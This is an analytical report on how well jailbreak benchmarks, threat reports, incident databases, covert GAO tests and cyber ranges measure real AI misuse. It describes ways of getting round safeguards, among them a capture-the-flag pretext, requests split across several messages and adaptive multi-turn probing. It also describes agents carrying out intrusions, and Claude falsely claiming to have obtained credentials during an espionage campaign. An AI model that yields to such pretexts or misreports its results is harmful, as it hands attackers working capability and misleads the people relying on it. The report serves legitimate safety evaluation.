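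Some of the variation comes from such errors, and some from disagreement about what counts as success. A grader can check whether the model did what the user asked, or whether the reply could hurt anybody. In one case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. A grader that only searches for refusal phrases could count this as a successful attack.

Large differences in success rate remained whichever grader was used. Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, and its success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the weaker attack's under every grader. Only one person did the hand grading, and both models are small and old, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

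### What 520 refusals establish

Suppose that the grading is perfect and a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench. If the model fails on a share *p* of requests like these, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run of *n* requests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Kaur uses this to calculate what a clean run rules out. With 520 requests, the chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.57%. (Dividing three by the number of requests gives almost the same answer.)

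This is useful for common failures, but models with rare ones usually pass:

| True failure rate | Chance of refusing all 520 | Requests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would almost always get a perfect score on AdvBench, yet it would fail about 100 times a day if it received a million requests daily.

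### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Kaur also compares how much a clean run and a single failure should change a tester's mind. Suppose that an old model failed at rate *p*, and the tester wants to know whether the new one fails just as often or half as often. The strength of a result as evidence is its probability if the rate is unchanged, divided by its probability if the rate has halved. For a clean run, this ratio is

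[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

and for exactly one failure it is

2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 independent requests, this gives:

| Old failure rate | No failures | One failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 that the rate has halved | 6.8 to 1 that the rate has halved |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 that the rate has halved | 1.5 to 1 that it is unchanged |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 that the rate has halved | 1.9 to 1 that it is unchanged |

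If the old failure rate was one in 100, the tester should expect about five failures in 500 prompts at that rate, and two or three at half that rate. A run with no failures is then strong evidence of improvement. Even a single failure suggests improvement, because it is fewer than the tester would expect at either rate.

If the old rate was one in 10,000, the tester should expect a clean run whether or not the rate has changed, so a clean run is almost worthless as evidence. A failure would be surprising in both cases, but it is nearly twice as likely if the rate is unchanged. The two results carry equal weight when the old rate is about one in 750 for a test of 520 requests, or about one in 144,000 for a test of 100,000. A larger test therefore makes clean runs informative about rarer failures.

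The imbalance between a failure and a clean result is much greater when the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. A reproduced failure almost proves that it can, but a clean run is very weak evidence that it can't, because a model capable of a rare failure would probably have passed too.

Kaur's calculation also shows how a skilled red team can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If unsafe models fail once in 1,000 requests and acceptable ones half as often, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

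If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is safe, however high the team's usual success rate. Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, they count as one trial.

### Prompts that repeat one another

AdvBench's 520 requests include 24 slight variations on asking how to build a bomb, according to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest, so the other 23 add little information.

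Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem:

effective number of prompts = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation is 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean run rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. A tester would also have to estimate the correlation, which developers rarely report.

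Sampling several replies to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five replies to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the published figure doesn't show what share of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Users would care about that rate because they receive individual replies.

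### From benchmark prompts to real requests

Even with independent prompts and a perfect grader, the 0.57% limit applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Suppose a model refuses every direct request but complies when somebody spreads the request over several messages. AdvBench contains only single messages, so the model would pass it, even if it had a million prompts. The model's failure rate with real attackers could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on how many use several messages.

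A clean run on one distribution of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for another, as Kaur argues, unless the tester makes an assumption that links them. If a tester assumes, for example, that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the real failure rate could be at most ten times the test rate. A clean run on 520 independent prompts would then limit the real rate to 5.7%.

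OpenAI's researchers fitted a line between earlier models' scores on Challenging Prompts and their real failure rates. For violent wrongdoing, models that scored worse on the prompts tended to fail less often in deployment. The researchers could detect this because they had deployment data, which someone with only a benchmark score lacks.

Kaur compared the two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with real chatbot messages from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. The results suggest that the benchmarks are a poor match for ordinary use. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages when Kaur compared the words in each text. The figures were almost the same, 0.19 and 0.055, when she compared a language model's representations of their meaning. AdvBench and HarmBench were also at least as far from each other as from the real messages, so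 agreement between them would not show that either represents deployment.

The gap does not measure how far AdvBench is from real attacks. The texts in any collection on a narrow subject, such as baking, would be more similar to each other than to general conversation. Even if AdvBench matched the wording of real attacks perfectly, its average similarity to these messages would be low.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks too. They are full of phrases such as "commit identity theft", which it says even unskilled criminals rarely use. This is plausible, but establishing it would require a record of what criminals type, as well as a count of words in the benchmarks.

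### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A deployed model may receive a million times as many requests as its developer tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of these requests from a small sample. A model that refuses a prompt once may still give a harmful reply on the thousandth try, so they estimated each test prompt's probability of producing one and then looked at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.

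The method assumes that these extreme values follow a regular pattern. If *p*ₙ is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log(−log *p*ₙ) should rise in a straight line with log *n* as *n* grows. The researchers fit this line to the ten worst prompts and extend it. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 will be above 0.56% and one in 100,000 above about 2%.

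Jones and colleagues tested Claude models with requests, written by a language model, for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast how likely the most successful of up to 90,000 others was to get a harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high.

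The average forecast error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the probability of useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies and searched them for keywords, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

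The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Both assumptions held in the experiments because the researchers drew the "test" and "deployment" requests from the same synthetic collection. They did not study what happens when the two differ. The method can therefore help account for the larger scale of deployment, but not for differences in content. The researchers tested increases in scale of up to about a thousandfold. They think larger extrapolations would work, but checking one directly would take millions or billions of requests.

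### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

Measuring a rare failure by sampling replies directly takes a very large number of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but over 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

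To get such estimates with fewer replies, they used importance sampling, an established statistical method. They made an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more readily, sampled replies from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = the average, over all sampled replies, of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

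If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute force but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000.

The correction works only if the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If the copy almost never fails in some way that the original sometimes does, the estimate will usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that the copy should raise the probability of every way of failing by a similar factor, because otherwise the weights used in the correction become unstable. Testers also need access to the model's parameters, which outsiders lack for closed models, and any grading errors carry over into the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble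 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered copy, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies that seem likely to turn harmful.

More importantly for predicting deployment, each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will reply to somebody who asks for the same thing in slightly different words.

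Angell and colleagues then measured the risk for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and, using a method like that of Jones and colleagues, accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests, generated by the same model. They say that estimating failure rates for ordinary requests "in the wild" would be a valuable next step.

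The same kind of weighting could in principle correct for unrepresentative prompts. A tester would weight each kind of prompt by its share of deployment prompts divided by its share of test prompts. This can't correct for kinds of request that the test leaves out, and it requires knowing what people ask for in deployment. For deliberate misuse, the best available evidence of that is records of attempts that developers and investigators have caught.

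## Recorded misuse: threat reports, incident databases and covert tests

Red-teamers usually ask a model for something forbidden and, if it refuses, try to get around the refusal, but many people who misuse deployed models never need to do this. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) examined about 200 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved features available to any customer and took little technical skill. The most common tactics were imitating real people and faking evidence.

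Those cases came from public reports, which over-represent misuse that outsiders can see, such as a fake video of a politician. Scammers who used a chatbot to translate messages would rarely have made the news. AI companies can see such use in their logs, and several now publish threat reports on accounts they have banned.

### Seven operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes seven operations.

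| Who ran it | Purpose | Main requests to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scammers, very likely in Cambodia | A fake dating service for Indonesian men | Adverts, romantic messages, translation, office work |
| Scammers, very likely in Cambodia | Fake law firms that offered to recover money lost in earlier scams | Translation, letters in a lawyer's style, forged membership cards |
| Users likely in China | Approaches to US officials and analysts | Emails offering paid consulting, public facts about US agencies |
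| Users in several countries, one of them for hire | Defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | News articles, batches of comments |
| A user likely in Russia | Propaganda about African politics | Long articles, social media posts |
| Users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Pro-Russian propaganda | Posts in several languages, plans for campaigns in Africa |
| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Harassing dissidents and discrediting a Japanese politician | Editing of progress reports, and a campaign plan that the model refused to help with |

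Most of these requests would look ordinary from anyone else. The fake law firms mainly wanted translations of their messages to and from victims, sometimes into "American English". The dating scammers asked for help with their website and accounts, and had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A few workers were open about what they did, for instance giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

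An attack success rate can't measure much of this. When a model translates a letter, it does what nearly everyone making that request needs, so a tester would have no reason to mark the reply as a failure. The harm comes from the sender's purpose, which the message may not reveal. The same problem applies to the propaganda. Anyone may write a comment praising Russia, and the deception is in posting it from accounts made to look as if they belong to unconnected people.

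Later reports describe similar work. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts likely based in China asked for social media content, as well as code to automate logins and help sorting usernames and links into worksheets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that an Iranian government-backed group used AI models to look up official email addresses and research possible business partners.

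### Pretexts, split tasks and jailbreaks

Some users hide their purpose by splitting the work into separate requests. The users who approached US officials asked where federal offices were, which websites American finance professionals used, how to install face-swapping software, and how to word a consulting offer. OpenAI notes that some of these requests resembled ordinary recruitment or software support. The requests and the fake company behind them together looked like an attempt to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service. A grader who read one reply at a time would probably have passed every reply.

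Other attackers invent an innocent reason for their requests. Google describes one who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that had already been broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems set up for it, and Gemini helped. The attacker kept using this excuse for several weeks to support phishing and other attacks.

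This is a very simple jailbreak. It supports the view of Bullwinkel and colleagues that real attackers favour simple methods over machine-optimised strings of characters. It also resembles red-teaming more closely than the scams do, because the attacker was refused, changed the story and kept what worked. A test that sends each request once would have recorded only the refusal.

None of OpenAI's seven accounts centres on a jailbreak. Seven cases that the company chose to publish are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that whether someone needs a jailbreak depends on the kind of misuse. Fraud and propaganda consist largely of ordinary writing, which a model will do for anyone. Models are trained to withhold instructions for a weapon or an attack on a computer system, so people who want those are more likely to need a pretext or a jailbreak.

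Another reason not to dismiss jailbreak tests on this evidence is that the logs show how people behave towards models that already refuse blunt requests. Some users may have given up after a refusal, and others may have learned to ask only for translations. If developers removed the safeguards because few recorded offenders had to get around them, blunt requests might become much more common.

### When the model refused

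The clearest example in OpenAI's report of what happened after a refusal involves the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and negative comments for others to amplify. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

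OpenAI found hashtags and memes online that matched the progress report but did not appear to come from its models. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines. The refusal would count as a success on a red-team test, and OpenAI's model did behave as intended, but the campaign still went ahead. The refusal might have delayed it or made it worse organised, but nobody can tell from these records.

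Attackers can also use several models together. The user who wrote about African politics asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described threat actors combining models like this. A test of one model can therefore predict whether that model will help an attacker, but the harm may depend more on whether the attacker can get help from any capable model.

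### The same text, very different effects

Company reports can sometimes show what happened to a model's output after it was generated, which red-team exercises rarely do. In one case, a Rybar-linked user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. A grader would have given the posts much the same score because they came from the same prompt, but their view counts differed by a factor of more than 2,600.

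The campaign against Takaichi had little reach. The videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so defences outside the AI model evidently mattered too.

OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread. The operations in Argentina and Africa reached the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published some of their articles. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. The group's operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

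The group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see it using the models to make campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that local employees seem to have written much of what the centre published, without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Still, the operation with the highest impact rating relied on the model mainly for office work, so its impact is weak evidence of how harmful the model's replies were.

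### What changed after 2024

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons development and cyberattacks. The people behind them included suspected state groups, commercial spyware vendors, criminals and political activists. The report describes systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, as well as a network of fake dating apps.

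These cases change the meaning of the finding that misuse takes little skill. In the cases from 2023 and early 2024, people with few skills mostly did simple things, such as making a fake picture. By 2026, according to Anthropic, individuals were hacking several victims at once in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work instead of just answering questions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) similarly describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use.

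Red-team prompts that ask for a paragraph of forbidden text represent this kind of misuse poorly. A tester would have to give an agent tools and a long task, then see how much of the task the agent completes.

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence of what some attackers can now do with AI, but they do not show that skilled or automated attacks have become a larger share of all misuse, because the company would have left out routine scams even if those had grown faster. The cases are also hard to compare with the 2024 survey because they come from company investigations, while the survey relies on public reports.

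### Incident databases

Two public collections cover AI harms more broadly. The AI Incident Database gathers reports, mainly from the news, of events in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. The monitor also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

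Both collections include many incidents that do not involve chatbots, such as self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match. Fraud and impersonation using faked voices, pictures or video also appear often. Jailbreak benchmarks overlap only partly with these harms. HarmBench, for example, has categories for cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright, misinformation and harassment. A text benchmark can test whether a model will write a script for a fraudulent phone call, but not whether another program can copy a relative's voice well enough to deceive the victim.

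Benchmarks also overrepresent some harms. Many of their prompts concern weapons capable of mass killing, while incident databases consist mostly of smaller harms, so the mix of prompts in a benchmark is a poor forecast of the mix of harms. The weapons prompts may still be worth the effort because the harm would be so severe, and safeguards may partly explain the absence of such cases.

Incident databases are most useful to testers as a source of scenarios. A red team could take a recorded fraud, work out what the offender needed from a model at each step, and test those requests in order. This would partly correct the bias towards harms that testers can imagine, but it would still miss harms that nobody has noticed.

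### Why recorded cases do not give a rate

A developer might hope to divide the number of recorded cases by the number of conversations and compare the result with a red-team failure rate. The number of published cases, however, depends on several things besides the rate of misuse:

published cases = conversations × share that are misuse × share of misuse detected × share of detected cases published

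Suppose two companies each handle a billion conversations, and one in 100,000 at each company, or 10,000 in total per company, is used for crime. The first company detects 5% of these and the second detects 40%. If both publish 2% of what they detect, the first publishes 10 cases and the second 80. Misuse then looks eight times more common at the second company, although it is equally common at both and the second catches far more of it.

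News-based databases have the same problem and usually lack even the number of conversations. Journalists also lose interest in familiar harms. They may stop reporting voice-cloning fraud once it becomes common, for example, so the number of recorded cases could level off while the harm continues to grow.

Nobody knows what share of misuse companies detect. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Detection tools probably find blatant requests more easily than innocent-looking ones. OpenAI began investigating the propaganda about African politics only after a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook, where some of the posts had appeared. A user who posted nothing in public would have been harder to find. Successful offenders have good reason to stay hidden, and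 those who describe themselves as scammers are probably not the most careful.

Companies then choose what to study and publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts it had banned, chosen because it had enough detail to examine the attackers' techniques. Percentages from this group therefore describe well-documented attackers, and people who tried once and left would be under-represented, even though they might be the majority.

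The amount of damage is uncertain as well. OpenAI estimates that the dating scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims. It also could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails approaching US officials.

Ecologists and epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases they have missed. Suppose that a company finds 100 malicious accounts, an outside group independently finds 50, and ten accounts are on both lists. The company has found a fifth of the accounts on the outside group's list. If it has found the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 500. The method requires the two groups to work independently, which is hard to arrange when companies and investigators share leads. It also underestimates the total when the same careful users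 evade both groups.

Investigators could do better by choosing accounts at random and reading all of each account's conversations together. OpenAI sampled conversations at random in its study of GPT-5 models and obtained real rates, but it graded one reply at a time. That method works for replies that are harmful in themselves but would miss most of the translations in the law-firm scam. Reading whole accounts would be slow, raise privacy concerns, and find few cases of rare misuse. But it would at least show how common fraud is compared with the blunt requests that fill jailbreak benchmarks.

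### Covert tests of four chatbots

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by posing as malicious users of a live product. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in spring 2026. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released publicly in November, covers four tests, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO gave two chatbots a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

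GAO assigned the scenarios at random and did not disclose which company's product gave which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank the four. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and used individual subscriber accounts. They would stop once a chatbot had given them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

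The investigators began with prewritten prompts taken from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE. These failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answers and using what GAO calls common techniques for getting round safeguards. In under 12 hours, every chatbot gave them information that GAO judged usable for an attack.

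This is the most informative part of the exercise for judging fixed prompt sets. The investigators would have reported a clean result for all four products if they had stopped after the prewritten prompts, but the same products failed within hours against people who adapted their approach.

GAO reports that its prompts triggered the safeguards in every case, leading to refusals, removed information or suspended accounts. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history a day after testing. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were deliberate or errors. An ordinary benchmark would not have tested account suspensions, which in these tests came too late to keep the information from the investigators.

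OpenAI disputed how badly ChatGPT had done. It reviewed 325 of the replies and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. That figure and GAO's finding may both be right, because a few bad replies could have supplied what the plan needed, or the investigators could have assembled it from individually acceptable replies. GAO may also have counted information that OpenAI thinks a chatbot should give to anybody. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without the conversations, but a failure rate per reply is a poor measure of whether a persistent user will succeed.

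GAO went further than most red teams in checking whether the information would work. It consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and its investigators visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the suggested materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device or carry out any attack. GAO's standard was that somebody "would likely be able to carry out plans" made with the information, which is a weaker claim than that an attack would succeed. A real novice would also not have had these experts to identify which parts of the advice were sound.

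These tests fall between a red-team exercise and a record of real misuse. The companies did not know they were dealing with investigators, just as the card dealers in List's experiment did not know that some buyers were part of it. But the users were invented, and government investigators have different incentives from real attackers. The tests also can't show how many people would attempt such misuse, or how many would persist for hours.

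The four tests show that these products could fail in this way in spring 2026, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a similar team would succeed. If the tests were independent trials with the same chance of success, four successes out of four would imply a success rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence, because 0.47⁴ is about 5%. The trials were probably not independent, since investigators could apply what they learned on one chatbot to the next. The companies have changed their products since the spring, and only repeating the tests would show whether the changes helped.

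GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but argues that the chatbots helped by turning it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so they do not show how long the same investigators would have taken with an ordinary search engine. Testing this claim of uplift would require a second group to work on the same scenarios without AI.

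## Simulated networks and real intrusions

GAO's investigators collected plans for attacks but did not carry them out. Hacking is easier to test in full, because testers can build a target and let an AI agent attack it. The target, called a cyber range, is a mock company network with its own computers, accounts and security controls. Testers give the model tools, tell it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the best-known of these tests in 2026.

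A range shows whether a model can carry an attack through from start to finish, which a list of forbidden requests can't show. But it differs from a real attack in several ways:

| Feature | On AISI's ranges | In a real attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders | Nobody watches or responds | Anything from nobody to a full-time security team |
| Starting access | The model starts with a connection to the network | The attacker usually has to find a way in |
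| Safeguards | Switched off for the tests published in December 2026 | On, unless the attacker evades them or uses a model without them |
| Cost of being caught | None | Lost access, and possibly arrest |
| The network | Small, with no real users | Often large and untidy, with people who make mistakes |
| Human help | None | The attacker can choose targets and step in |

Most of these differences make an attack on the range easier than a real one, but the lack of human help makes it harder. A small network could be easier or harder to attack, since it has fewer ways in but less to search.

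### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI's earlier simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and its builders left a route through it for an attacker to find. The route has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

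AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the route, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder also reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

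Completion rates on a long route can also rise suddenly. If a model has the same chance *q* of getting through each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is *q*³², which is about 3% when *q* is 90% and 72% when *q* is 99%. This model is rough, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others, but it shows why the average number of completed steps gives an earlier warning than the completion rate, which can stay at zero while a model improves a great deal.

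AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has many standard protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received that goal with no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

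| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". During the attack, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen such original security research on its ranges before.

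Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% for this model on this network from this starting position. AISI had planned a harder start, but a mistake in setting up the network let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began as attackers who already had a foothold.

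The result therefore covers only the later part of an intrusion. A model that got its first foothold in one company in 20, and then always took control, would succeed against 5% of companies, not 100%. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits that AISI acknowledges. The network ran automated protection software, but one of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Everything ran on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

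AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's threshold for that rating is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This criterion is about what a model can do, so a cyber range is a good way to test it.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also reports a large improvement. Astra succeeded in 59% of end-to-end attack scenarios on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set that uses real software and hardware. Both evaluators ranked Astra above Sol, but the gap was 32 percentage points in Irregular's scenarios and 100 on Zero Energy. The size of such a gap depends heavily on the test's difficulty.

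### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, before any of these results, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them.

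Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

The 80 to 90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and Claude, not how far Claude would have got alone. People chose the targets and corrected the campaign's course, and it might have failed without those few decisions. Claude's errors also matter more in a real intrusion than on a range, where testers can check a claimed success against the right answer. Real attackers have to find out for themselves whether a stolen password works.

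The campaign nonetheless gives reason not to treat a failed range test as reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same autumn as the campaign, never finished The Last Ones in AISI's April 2026 comparison. A model that can't complete an attack alone can still do most of the work for someone who can supply the missing parts.

### Automated attacks in 2026

The best-documented intrusions of 2026 involve ARTEX, a free program that directs language models through the stages of a cyberattack. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing, which makes it a red-teaming tool. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that various attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target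 to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another intrusion, affecting customers of a cloud backup service, exposed more than 2,250 further customer accounts. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies kept circulating.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. They can choose Claude or GPT models, but the attackers whose systems investigators examined mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's. According to the FBI, these models were capable enough, cost little, and showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing.

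The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and later called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, notes that the Commission did not name the AI tool, although POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. At first the Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly. Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reported that it later found the attack had exposed names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its training site.

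This case shows that a range's definition of success can be a poor measure of harm. The Commission took several services offline to protect them, so its own response probably caused part of the disruption. An attacker can also steal a list of names without full control of a network. An attempt that stops at step 22 of The Last Ones counts as a failure, though the same progress inside a real company could be a serious breach.

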